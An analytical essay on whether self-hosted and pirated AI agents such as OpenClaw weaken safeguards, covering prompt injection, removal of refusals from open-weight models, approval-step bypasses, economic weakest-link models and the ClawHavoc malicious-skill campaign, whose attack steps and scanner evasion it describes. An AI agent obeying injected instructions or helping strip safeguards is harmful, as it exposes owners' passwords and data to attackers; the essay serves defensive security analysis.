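# Hobbyist and pirated AI agents as the weakest link in safeguards against AI harm

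## What vendor safeguards cover, and what an unvetted agent lacks

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Companies like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell agents with protections built into and around them, but many people run agents that no company has checked. Some build or host their own from open-source parts, which is lawful and often a hobby. Others run copies of leaked or stolen software. One worry in AI security is that these unvetted agents are the weakest link, allowing harm however well vendors guard their own products.

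An unvetted agent can run on the same computer as a vetted one. For example, someone might write software on the family computer with a vendor's coding agent, which asks before it runs an unfamiliar command. They might also have installed a free assistant that sorts email and answers messages on the household's WhatsApp account. Both programs run under one login. Unless someone has arranged otherwise, the assistant can open the passwords and access keys that the coding agent uses, and it can change files that the coding agent will later read. A small office with a shared Slack account is in much the same position. The vendor has tested the coding agent and monitors it, but only the owner has looked at how the assistant works on this machine.

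### OpenClaw

The assistant in this example could well be OpenClaw, the best-known self-hosted agent. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as a weekend project. He first called it Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, the Anthropic model it then ran on. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and the project became Moltbot in January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agents. OpenAI hired Steinberger that February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenClaw would continue in a foundation with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, 2026). By July the foundation existed as an American non-profit, and the code remains under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it.

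OpenClaw runs on the owner's laptop, home server or rented machine and takes orders through chat apps, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack and Teams, according to its launch post. The owner chooses the underlying model, which can be a vendor's (Claude, GPT, Gemini) or one that runs locally. The agent can read files, browse the web, send email and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. It also acts unprompted, and the United Nations University describes a background program that starts on a timer and works while the owner sleeps.

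The number of OpenClaw users is uncertain. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* gives about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks for August 26, 2026, but a star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so neither shows that anyone runs the program. Li and colleagues repeat a figure of more than 3 million monthly users for late April. In July, OpenClaw's foundation wrote of 4.5 million "new claws" every week, without defining a claw. That weekly figure exceeds the monthly user figure for April, so it more likely counts installations or downloads than new people. Interest has also fallen well below its March peak, as Franzen (2026) noted in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*. A fair guess is that OpenClaw had millions of users at some point this year, but a more precise estimate would be speculation.

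OpenClaw's code is maintained. The foundation employs engineers, OpenAI has supplied security tools, and Microsoft has built a business product, Scout, on OpenClaw's technology. But usually no one checks the individual installation: the settings its owner chose, the add-ons, and the accounts it can reach.

### The parts of an agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows a request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet through an agent similar to OpenClaw. The message arrives through a gateway, which controls who may talk to the agent. The harness, the software around the model, then combines the agent's standing instructions, its notes about the user, descriptions of its tools and the request into one long text, which it sends to the model. The model returns a tool call, in this case a query to a weather service. The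 harness runs the query, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This loop continues until the model signals that the job is finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

Vendors have the most control over the model, which they train to refuse some requests. A closed model runs only on servers the vendor controls, so the vendor can also filter the text going in and out, monitor accounts for misuse, and withdraw a bad version. For example, OpenAI went back to the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

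Permission prompts, which are requests for approval before the agent does something risky, belong in the **harness**. A vendor's coding agent typically has them, along with limits on which folders and tools it may use. Pirch and colleagues exclude coding agents from their study on the ground that these have tighter control over tools and privileges, but they assumed this and didn't measure it.

OpenClaw, by contrast, runs commands on the owner's machine without approval prompts by default. *Security trust model*, a page of the project's documentation, calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", on the grounds that a personal assistant has one trusted operator, who would only find the prompts a nuisance. Sandboxing, which confines a program to certain files and network addresses, is also off until the owner turns it on, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. Owners can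 switch on both protections, which version 2.0 strengthened in August 2026, but they may not use them. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment from earlier that year which found that most users had told OpenClaw to approve whole classes of action automatically. They also list four flaws that let a command bypass the approval step. In one, a user who chose "always allow" approved only the outer wrapper of a command, so an attacker could later change what was inside.

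**Skills** are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, mostly through written instructions and sometimes with scripts attached. Pirch and colleagues stress that a skill does not fix a sequence of steps. The model reads the description and picks the tools as it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions each time. This makes skills hard for both vendors and hobbyists to check in advance. Vendors' protection is also weakest here, since users can add other people's skills to vendors' agents too.

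**Credentials** are the passwords and keys that let the agent into email, calendars, chat and the model itself. The March 2026 version of OpenClaw that Li and colleagues examined stored them as plain text in a file in the owner's home folder, and its tools ran with the full permissions of the owner's login. Version 2.0 handles secrets better, but on the family computer, a program with those permissions can generally read whatever other programs have saved under the same login, so the agent can read their data and they can read the agent's.

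**Channels** are the routes by which instructions and content enter and leave an agent. A coding agent mostly takes instructions from the person at the keyboard. Everyone the owner allows to message an OpenClaw agent can use its powers, including running commands if the owner has enabled that. According to the project's documentation, this is acceptable among people who trust one another, but everyone else should run separate copies. A family group chat probably qualifies, though if a member loses a phone, whoever finds it could also gain access to the agent.

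### Which safeguards survive

The table sorts agents by who made the harness and where the model runs.

| Kind of agent | Trained refusals | Vendor's filters and account monitoring | Vendor's permission prompts and tool limits | Vendor can fix or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-run | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the user switches them off | Yes |
| Home-built, calling a vendor's model | Yes | Yes, for whatever passes through the model | No; only what the harness offers and the owner turns on | The model only |
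| Home-built, on an open-weight model | At first, but the owner can remove them | No | No | No |
| Pirated | Yes if the copy calls the vendor's model; removable if it runs on stolen weights | Only if the copy calls the vendor's model | Perhaps present in copied code, but anyone can delete them | Not the copied part |

A home-built agent that calls a vendor's model is only partly guarded. It keeps the model's refusals and the vendor's monitoring of the account, but it loses the vendor's permission prompts. Because the harness sends each tool result back to the model, the vendor's systems may have a fairly full record of what the agent is doing. However, the vendor doesn't control the computer the agent runs on. It can decline to answer the next call, but by then the harness has already carried out the last action the model requested.

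Many OpenClaw installations must be of this kind. According to OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0, first-time setup starts with whatever is already on the computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, access keys and local models. The family's assistant may therefore use the same paid account as the coding agent. The two could look like one customer to the vendor, and a ban over the assistant's activity might also shut out the coding agent.

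Far fewer vendor safeguards remain with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download. Casper and colleagues point out that an owner can trivially disable any external filter and can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Thousands of text models adapted in this way are already in circulation. The vendor cannot see the traffic to downloaded copies or recall them, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. They estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, but this is only modest reassurance, since an agent does not need the best model to delete files or forward passwords.

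The safeguards that remain on a pirated agent depend on what was taken. If the copied harness code still calls the vendor's model, the vendor can see the account, though the account may be stolen too. Someone who steals the weights is in the same position as someone with an open-weight model, but without a licence. An "unlocked" copy from a stranger may also contain something the stranger added.

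A home-built agent is not always laxer than a vendor's. NemoClaw, Nvidia's package for running OpenClaw, puts the whole agent in a sandbox and filters its network traffic. A user who switches off every prompt in a vendor's coding agent loses much of the protection listed in the top row.

### Prompt injection and the software supply chain

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads and then obeys. It works because the harness combines the owner's request, web pages and strangers' emails into a single text for the model, and nothing reliably marks which parts are orders. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, including NemoClaw, mix trusted and untrusted text in this way. Warnings in the agent's standing instructions are also just text, so later text can override them. The danger is greatest when an agent has private data, reads outside content and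 can send things out, a combination that Li and colleagues, following Microsoft, call the "lethal trifecta". An attacker could then use one email to make the agent find a tax return and post it somewhere. An injected instruction can also survive a restart if it gets into the agent's memory files, which OpenClaw loads every time it starts. In his launch post, Steinberger called the problem unsolved across the industry. Pirch and colleagues doubt that anyone will make models resistant to it in the foreseeable future, and recommend that the harness enforce its limits as if an attacker already controlled the model. Vendors' agents are also exposed to prompt injection, since they read web pages and emails too.

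An attacker can also come in through the software supply chain, which is all the outside code, people and services a program depends on. OpenClaw's supply chain is long. Version 2.0 alone contains more than 16,000 separate changes by 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. OpenClaw also relies on packages from public registries and uses skills from marketplaces where some of the offerings are malicious. An open-weight model may pass through several people or organisations before it reaches the user, and Casper and colleagues warn that any of them could plant a hidden behaviour. A vendor depends on outside packages too, but it has staff to watch them and can push a fix to its customers. OpenClaw issued 106 releases in the 230 days before version 2.0, but each fix helps only the owners who install it.

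### Two harms and three premises

An owner can misuse an agent, or an outsider can take it over, and different safeguards address each threat. Refusals, filters and account monitoring work mainly against a malicious owner. Someone who wants help with malware has to get the request past the model and leaves a record with the vendor in the attempt. A permission prompt is useless here because the owner who answers it wants the harm done. In a takeover, the owner is the victim, and a prompt that displays a strange command gives them a chance to stop it. Refusals help less, since the attacker's instruction may look like ordinary office work, such as opening a file and emailing it to a particular address.

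A home-built agent on a vendor's model keeps most of the protection against its owner but loses much of the protection against outsiders. An owner who uses an open-weight model can remove both. The best evidence of owner misuse in Casper and colleagues concerns models, not agents. People who make synthetic images of child sexual abuse now mostly use altered open-weight image generators, which they didn't have to break into anything to get. Most writing on OpenClaw's security concerns harm from outsiders. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who reaches the agent only through its channels or through things it reads, such as skills, files and websites. The project's own documentation describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

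The claim that unvetted agents are the weakest link then rests on three premises:

1. Outsiders take over unvetted agents, or owners misuse them, more often than happens with guarded agents.
2. The damage crosses to guarded agents or to the people who use them.
3. This route matters more than failures on the vendors' own side.

The first claim is about rates, so testing it requires a count of agents as well as incidents. A long list of victims might mean only that OpenClaw is popular. OpenClaw's usage figures show how unreliable the count of agents is.

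The second premise requires a path, and the family computer has several, such as a shared folder, a saved password or a message from an account that everyone trusts. Even with a path, an attack may fail. If the assistant plants an instruction in a project file, the coding agent's own refusals and prompts may still block it. A stolen password is worse in this respect, because the attacker can use it without going through the coding agent.

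The third premise, a comparison between unvetted agents and vendors' agents, can be false even if the other two are true. A hijacked assistant in one house endangers that household and anyone it can message. A vendor may expose many customers at once if it ships a bad update or its agent follows malicious instructions on a web page.

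## When the least protected agent sets the risk for all

Economists studied weakest links long before anyone ran an AI agent. They asked how much work people put into something that protects a whole group, such as a flood wall, when each person pays for their own part. The answer depends on how the separate efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian's 2004 chapter on computer systems, analyzes three possibilities that the economist Jack Hirshleifer had compared in 1983. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n people.

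| Rule | Protection everyone gets | Varian's city wall | An example with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | One wall, only as good as its lowest point | Two agents on the family computer can both read a saved bank password. A thief needs to hijack only the less protected one. |
| Total effort | x₁ + … + xₙ | One wall, as strong as all the builders' work combined | A criminal wants to hijack as many home-run agents as possible to send spam. The haul depends on how well their owners protect them overall. |
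| Best shot | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | Several people check a new skill. If the most thorough one finds a hidden instruction and the marketplace removes the skill, everyone is safe. |

Only the bank password fits the phrase "weakest link". The same assistant could appear in all three rows, so whether a hobbyist agent is the weakest link depends on the attack and the asset.

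Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful member. Varian shows that the system will be no more reliable than the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost wants it to be. This might be a hobbyist who keeps nothing valuable on the machine and finds security settings tedious. Under the other two rules, the person with the highest ratio does all the work and everyone else free-rides. Larger groups are more likely to include someone who finds protection a great nuisance, so weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow. But if everyone has the same costs and benefits, the size of the group makes no difference. The problem comes from mixing owners whose costs and benefits differ, as when a vendor's agent and a home-built one share an office Slack account.

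People seem to understand the weakest-link rule when they can see it. In laboratory experiments where participants contributed in turn, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding under this rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Someone who slacks under the weakest-link rule lowers their own protection too. This is only mildly encouraging for agents, because the owner of a free assistant may not know that it can read the coding agent's keys.

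There are also cases in between. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranks the efforts from smallest to largest and adds them up with weights:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, the formula gives total effort. If w₁ is 1 and the rest are zero, it gives the weakest link. If the weights fall gradually, the least careful person matters most, but the others still matter. An instruction planted in a shared file probably fits this last case, since the coding agent may still block it. A readable password is much closer to the weakest-link case.

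### Two neighbours deciding whether to protect themselves

Pan Am flight 103, which blew up over Lockerbie in December 1988, carried a bomb in a bag that someone had checked in at Malta. The bag travelled through Frankfurt to London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this kind of case, in which an airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The paper then applies the model to computer networks.

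Two identical parties each decide whether to buy protection at cost c. Without protection, a party has a probability p of suffering a loss L that originates with itself. Protection reduces that probability to zero. An unprotected party also has a probability q of passing a loss to the other party, even if the other party is protected. Neither party can suffer L more than once.

If the neighbour has protection, the only danger starts at home. The average loss from going without protection is then pL, so protection is worth buying if its cost, c, is less than pL.

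If the neighbour has none, a party that protects itself pays c and still expects to lose qL to trouble from next door. A party that doesn't protect itself expects to lose pL at home and, if it escapes that (probability 1 − p), may still lose L to the neighbour's trouble. Protection then pays if

c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL

which simplifies to

c < pL(1 − q).

Protection is worth less next to a careless neighbour because, with probability q, the loss would have arrived anyway.

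Take p = 0.2, q = 0.3, L = 100 and c = 17. The two thresholds are 20 and 14, and the cost of protection lies between them. A party's expected costs are:

| | Neighbour protects | Neighbour doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Party protects | 17 | 17 + 30 = 47 |
| Party doesn't | 20 | 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 44 |

A party with a protected neighbour faces a cost of 17 if it also protects itself and 20 if it doesn't. If the neighbour is unprotected, protecting itself raises the party's cost from 44 to 47. Each party therefore does best by matching the other. They can settle into both protecting or neither protecting, and both outcomes are stable, although the second costs each party more than twice as much.

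In this example q is larger than p, which fits airlines, because a bag can pass harmlessly through one carrier and explode on the next. For computers, Kunreuther and Heal require q to be no larger than p, since a computer must be infected before it can infect others. Agents could fit either description, because a malicious skill might not harm the assistant's owner and only plant instructions in a shared folder. The paper's own example (p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000, c = 185) keeps q below p and also has two stable outcomes, because c lies between 180 and 200.

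Computers are also worse than planes because an infected machine can infect all the others, while a bomb explodes only once. On a network of n machines where nobody else has protection, an owner gains from buying protection only if c < pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. With the paper's numbers and ten machines, protection is worth buying only if it costs less than about 77, whereas the threshold for ten airlines is about 181. The threshold for computers falls towards zero as more unprotected machines join the network.

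The assumption that both parties are identical doesn't fit a vendor's customer and a hobbyist well, though. If their costs differ enough, the model has a stable outcome in which one protects and the other doesn't. In the example with L = 100, this happens if protection costs the careful owner less than 14 and the careless owner more than 20. This outcome is probably the common case with agents, since a vendor's prompts are usually on by default and OpenClaw's aren't. The careful owner keeps the protection and still expects to lose 30 to harm that spreads from the careless owner's agent.

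If enough owners protect their agents, the rest may follow. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extend the model to unlike parties and give the conditions under which this happens. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), is more pessimistic. It models institutions that can pass compromises to one another, and finds that a firm's best level of protection doesn't depend on what its neighbours do. Each firm guards against trouble that would come back to it and ignores the trouble it would pass to others. In this model, agreement among firms therefore achieves nothing, and the remedy is to require protection or cut the connections.

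The disagreement seems to depend on whether losses from separate break-ins add up. If each break-in does new damage, a careless neighbour adds qL to one's expected loss with or without protection, and protection is worth buying whenever c < pL. A thief who already has a bank password gains nothing by stealing it again, which fits Kunreuther and Heal's account. An agent that attackers use to delete files one week and send spam the next is closer to what Nagaraj and Lee describe.

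### A worked example

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. A guarded agent, meaning one that runs with its vendor's safeguards in place, has a 1% chance each year of compromise through its own faults. An unvetted agent on the same computer has a 30% chance, and half the time its compromise spreads to the guarded agent. The chance of trouble from next door is therefore 0.30 × 0.5 = 15%. The guarded agent has to escape both dangers, so its yearly risk is

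1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.15) ≈ 15.9%.

| Change | Guarded agent's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 15.9% |
| The vendor halves the guarded agent's own risk, to 0.5% | 15.4% |
| The owner halves the unvetted agent's risk, to 15% | 8.4% |
| The owner cuts transmission from 50% to 5% | 2.5% |

The vendor can do little here, since even a flawless guarded agent would have a 15% risk. Cutting transmission, for example by isolating the unvetted agent, lowers the risk most, partly because it is a tenfold cut while the other changes are halvings. Because the formula multiplies the transmission rate by the unvetted agent's own risk, reducing that risk tenfold, to 3%, would help the guarded agent just as much, and would also help the unvetted agent's owner. The argument for isolation therefore depends on a tenfold cut in transmission being easier to achieve, which is plausible because the owner doesn't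 have to repair a program that someone else wrote.

With these risks, the unvetted neighbour adds more danger than the guarded agent's own faults as long as the chance of transmission exceeds one in thirty (about 3.3%), which is far below 50%.

But many guarded agents can together pose more risk than one unvetted agent. Among 100 guarded agents with a 1% risk each and no unvetted agents alongside them, the chance that at least one fails during the year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even 36 guarded agents exceed the 30% risk of a single unvetted one. If an office runs 100 guarded agents and one unvetted agent, and any of them can open its customer list, the chance that an attacker gets in through at least one is about 74%. Banning the unvetted agent only lowers this to 63%.

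The comparison changes if the office cares about how many agents an attacker takes over. An unvetted agent that can reach all 100 guarded agents, with a 50% chance of passing a compromise to each, raises the expected number of compromised guarded agents from 1 a year to about 16. The increase depends as much on how many agents it can reach as on how easily it is compromised.

### Where the arithmetic could go wrong

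Multiplying the chances treats the failures as independent. Guarded agents from one vendor share a model and get the same updates, so they may well fail together. In the extreme case, a single flaw causes either all 100 to fail or none. The chance of any failure is then 1% instead of 63%, but all 100 would fail at once, so the expected number of failures is still one a year. Nagaraj and Lee regard this shared exposure as the central problem, because adding more agents built on the same model does not reduce it.

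The chance of transmission isn't a fixed 50% either, as some paths are much more likely to transmit a compromise than others. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, notes that when attackers compromise a supplier, the compromise passes to its customers automatically. A package that both agents install would pass on a compromise in the same way. Separating the agents may also achieve little if they keep the same credentials, since an attacker could use those to enter both sides directly.

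The most doubtful assumption is probably that attackers don't adapt. Bono's attacker picks the target with the highest expected payoff, which is vulnerability multiplied by value, so the best target may not be the weakest. An assistant that only posts to a gardening forum might be trivial to hijack but not worth the trouble. Nagaraj and Lee calculate how many agents must share a platform before the larger gain from attacking it outweighs the extra cost and the risk of getting caught. In their illustration, the number is a few dozen for an attacker who wants money and only five for one who mainly wants to cause damage. Their parameters are also invented, but a large vendor has so many customers that it could easily be the more attractive target.

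An unvetted agent might draw attacks away from its neighbours. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, describe a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker takes the least protected machine and leaves the others unharmed. They suggest that this game fits spammers, who need machines but don't care whose. A hobbyist agent that shares no accounts with anyone is this kind of target, and it can become a weak link only if an attacker can use it to reach someone else.

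Attackers who choose their targets also complicate the finding that people protect themselves too little. When one owner improves their protection, the attack may move to another owner. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) finds that this gives people a reason to spend too much on protection. The 1% and the 30% in the worked example are therefore linked, because better vendor safeguards could push attackers towards unvetted agents and raise the 30%.

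*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft report, observes that most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, which is another reason for caution about weakest links. It argues that this is because someone who attacks millions of people at once faces the total-effort rule, and the attack has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. This is less reassuring in 2026, when an AI agent can do such research very cheaply, and a hijacked assistant that reads its owner's email may already have access to the information. Bono argues that AI lets attackers substitute computing power for scarce skill.

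Replacing the invented numbers would take several kinds of data. Estimating the yearly risks requires reliable counts of compromises and of running agents, for both guarded and unvetted agents. Transmission should be easier to measure, since experimenters can compromise one agent on purpose and see how often a second is compromised as a result. A survey could establish how many guarded agents share a login, folder or account with an unvetted one. Incident reports can help show where attackers got in, but Nagaraj and Lee warn that they are biased. Most past attackers wanted money and went for smaller targets, so the reports are a poor guide to the rare attacker who would rather bring down a platform that everyone uses.

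## What counts of packages, skills and exposed agents show

The data needed to replace the invented 1% and 30% are mostly missing. Researchers have instead counted things that are easier to see, such as malicious skills in a marketplace or agents that respond to an internet scan. These counts are fair evidence of the dangers around an unvetted agent, but much weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed.

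### Ordinary packages and pirated software

Programmers build most software from packages that other people wrote, and those packages depend on further packages. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann et al., 2019) mapped these dependencies in npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. An attacker who stole one maintainer's account could affect thousands of packages. Even if an attacker had only a 0.1% chance per year of stealing any one account, independently of the others, the chance of stealing at least one of the 39 in a year would be almost 4%.

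The study maps routes an attack could take but doesn't measure how often anyone takes them, and its numbers are seven years old. *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) is more recent, but it surveyed developers about their worries instead of repeating the count. Respondents mentioned widely used packages no one maintains any more, and security tools that send so many warnings that real threats get lost among them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 74.8% of malicious packages on PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, reached end users.

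None of these figures are specific to unvetted agents, so they support a general worry about supply chains more than the claim that hobbyists are the weakest link.

The evidence on piracy is more specific, but it doesn't concern AI agents. Rahul Telang's *Does Online Piracy Make Computers Insecure?* (2018) tracked the home computers of 253 people, comparing the websites they visited with the malware on their machines. Doubling the time someone spent on piracy sites raised the number of malware files by about 20%. The study followed the same people over time, so the result is less likely to arise only because careless people visit such sites. But it covered general piracy sites, years before anyone could download an "unlocked" agent, and it counted malware files rather than stolen passwords. The study makes it plausible that pirated agents are riskier than hobbyist ones, whose owners can install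 from the official source. It doesn't measure how much riskier, and there seems to be no similar study of people who run pirated agents.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The most detailed evidence on agents comes from ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace for skills. In January 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, and uploads went through almost no checks before reaching users. The first malicious skill, a supposed trading bot for the betting site Polymarket, appeared on January 27, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. A mass release began on January 31, when seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills. One account, hightower6eu, supplied 354 of them.

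Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security firm Koi, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from an OpenClaw agent and validated each finding. He found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign. Koi (2026) exposed the campaign on February 1 and named it ClawHavoc.

The attack went roughly as follows:

1. The attackers uploaded skills that people were likely to search for, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and tools for summarizing YouTube videos. They also registered 29 variations on ClawHub's own name, including "cllawhub", for people who mistyped it. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), they inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills ranked above legitimate ones.
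2. Each skill came with long, professional-looking documentation, which the attackers had probably generated with AI. A section on prerequisites told the user to install a helper program first.
3. On Windows, the helper was a password-protected archive hosted on GitHub. The password was in the instructions, so a person could open the archive but an automatic scanner couldn't. On a Mac, the user copied a command from a text-sharing site. The command fetched a script, which fetched a program, removed the marker that macOS puts on downloaded files, and ran it.
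4. The Mac program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved browser passwords, the system keychain, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. The Windows program recorded keystrokes.

Little of this depends on AI. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test set for skill scanners, includes 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories, and 607 of them use a fake prerequisite. It describes most of them as old supply-chain abuse carried over to skills. The agent's own limits matter a great deal if it runs the installer for the owner, but they have no effect if the owner pastes the command into a terminal instead.

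Six skills in Koi's audit worked differently. Two contained a working Polymarket search tool with one malicious line about 180 lines into the code, which gave the attacker live control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Three told users to install a fake login program. The last, a weather tool called rankaj, sent the contents of OpenClaw's settings file to the attacker. Antiy notes that this file holds the keys for paid AI services such as Claude and OpenAI's models. On the family computer, a malicious skill in the hobbyist assistant could therefore let an outsider use the account behind the vendor's coding agent. Atomic Stealer would take the coding agent's saved keys along with other data, and both thefts are examples of the readable-password case.

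No one seems to have counted the victims. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, attributed almost 7,000 downloads to hightower6eu's skills. Antiy found 60 malicious skills from another account still available on February 5, with a total of 14,285 downloads. But if the attackers inflated these counts, the number of people who installed the skills may be much lower, and some of those people will have ignored the prerequisite.

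OpenClaw's maintainers manually removed the malicious skills they knew of, and Peter Steinberger added a reporting button that hid any skill once three users had reported it. Antiy judged this necessary but far from enough. PolySwarm, a malware-detection company, reported that the attackers moved to the comments under legitimate skills, where they posted malicious commands disguised as troubleshooting advice.

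ClawHavoc is a useful test case for any policy on unvetted agents because a policy could interrupt it at several points. It could stop a week-old account from publishing hundreds of skills, stop the marketplace from listing them, or stop the agent from running an unknown installer. If the installer ran anyway, the policy could still block the installed program from accessing other software's passwords.

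### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Published totals for ClawHub range from 76 to 1,184, and shares range from 0.3% to over a third. The figures differ mostly because people counted different things at different times.

ClawHub grew from under 2,000 skills at its launch in January to nearly 50,000 by April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). The 341 malicious skills Koi first counted made up 12% of the marketplace. By February 16 Koi's count had more than doubled to 824, but the share had fallen below 8% because ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, repeats a figure from Cisco of over 800 malicious skills, or "roughly 20% of the registry". That would imply a registry of about 4,000 skills, so the figure seems to combine Koi's later count with the registry's size in an earlier week.

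Antiy's figure of 1,184 covers every malicious package that had appeared on ClawHub by February 5, including those already removed. Li and colleagues attribute the rise from 341 to 1,184 to a widening investigation. That is partly right, but a cumulative total will also exceed a snapshot of the same marketplace. Only 12 accounts uploaded the 1,184 packages, and two of them uploaded 90%. Twenty-nine copies of one skill under different names count as 29 malicious skills, although they come from one attacker using one trick. Counting the copies isn't wrong, because they make it more likely that someone will come across one, but the total is a better measure of how many malicious packages were uploaded than of how many attackers there were.

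The security company Bitdefender reports in *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* that about 17% of the skills it analyzed in the first week of February behaved maliciously, but it doesn't say how many it analyzed or how it chose them. A sample weighted towards cryptocurrency tools would give a high figure, since 54% of the malicious skills were of that type.

Adding the most recent total, 575 malicious skills, to the others would count many of the same skills twice. Pogorelec (2026), in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, reported this total on November 10 from research by the security company Acronis. SecurityWeek had earlier drawn on Acronis's work to report "close to 600" skills from 13 accounts. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* attributes 334 of the 575 to the account hightower6eu and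 199 to sakaen736jih. Together these accounts published 93% of the skills, and they were already the two largest on Antiy's February list.

Some of the highest percentages count scanner warnings rather than confirmed malicious skills. *Context Matters* (2026) found that several scanners flagged between 16.7% and 41.9% of skills on ClawHub. A legitimate email skill may trigger a warning because it has to read private messages and send data out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, gives a "36.8% malicious-skill rate", but this is probably a mislabeled share of flagged skills, since it falls within the scanners' range and is far above any count that people confirmed by hand. At the other extreme, *Technical Report* (2026) lists 76 highly malicious skills that its researchers confirmed manually. This is a minimum, because they hadn't had time to review everything their detector flagged.

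*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 31, after months of removals, the marketplace's own automated review rated only 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious.

| Who counted | When | Malicious skills | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | February 1 | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| Antiy | February 5 | 1,184 | All packages ever uploaded; total not given | Unknown |
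| Bitdefender | First week of February | Not given | Not given | About 17% |
| Koi, update | February 16 | 824 | Over 10,700 | Under 8% |
| Koc and colleagues | May 31 | 206 | 67,453 | 0.3% |
| Acronis, in Pogorelec | Reported in November | Over 575 | Not given | Unknown |

An owner's risk depends heavily on the share of skills that are malicious. Someone who installs ten skills at random has a 72% chance of getting at least one malicious skill if 12% of all skills are malicious, but only about a 3% chance if 0.3% are. Real users don't choose at random, and the most popular tenth of skills receives nearly half of all downloads. The true risk could be higher than these figures if attackers push their skills up the rankings, or lower if users stick to well-known skills.

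### What the scanners missed

The fall to 0.3% reflects better screening and a larger marketplace, but the figure also depends on how well the screening detects malicious skills. After ClawHavoc, ClawHub began sending skills to VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines. VirusTotal (2026) also had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each skill and summarize what it does rather than what it claims to do. ClawHub added its own review system, ClawScan, and announced on June 1 that Nvidia would help with screening.

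Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw's foundation and Nvidia, describe how ClawScan uses three scanners to rate a skill. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware in the skill's files. A second scanner searches the text and code for dangerous patterns, such as commands that delete files. Nvidia's SkillSpector uses an AI model to judge whether the instructions give the agent more power than the skill needs. ClawScan passes all three results and information about the publisher to another AI model, usually GPT-5.5, which rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

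The three scanners rarely agreed. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one and just over 1% by all three. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan finally rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14. SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the 25,504 skills rated suspicious, more than VirusTotal did. Such differences would be expected if the tools look for different things, and Koc and colleagues argue for using them in layers. But agreement with ClawScan doesn't show that a scanner is accurate, because ClawScan's verdict is also automatic and partly based on the scanners' results.

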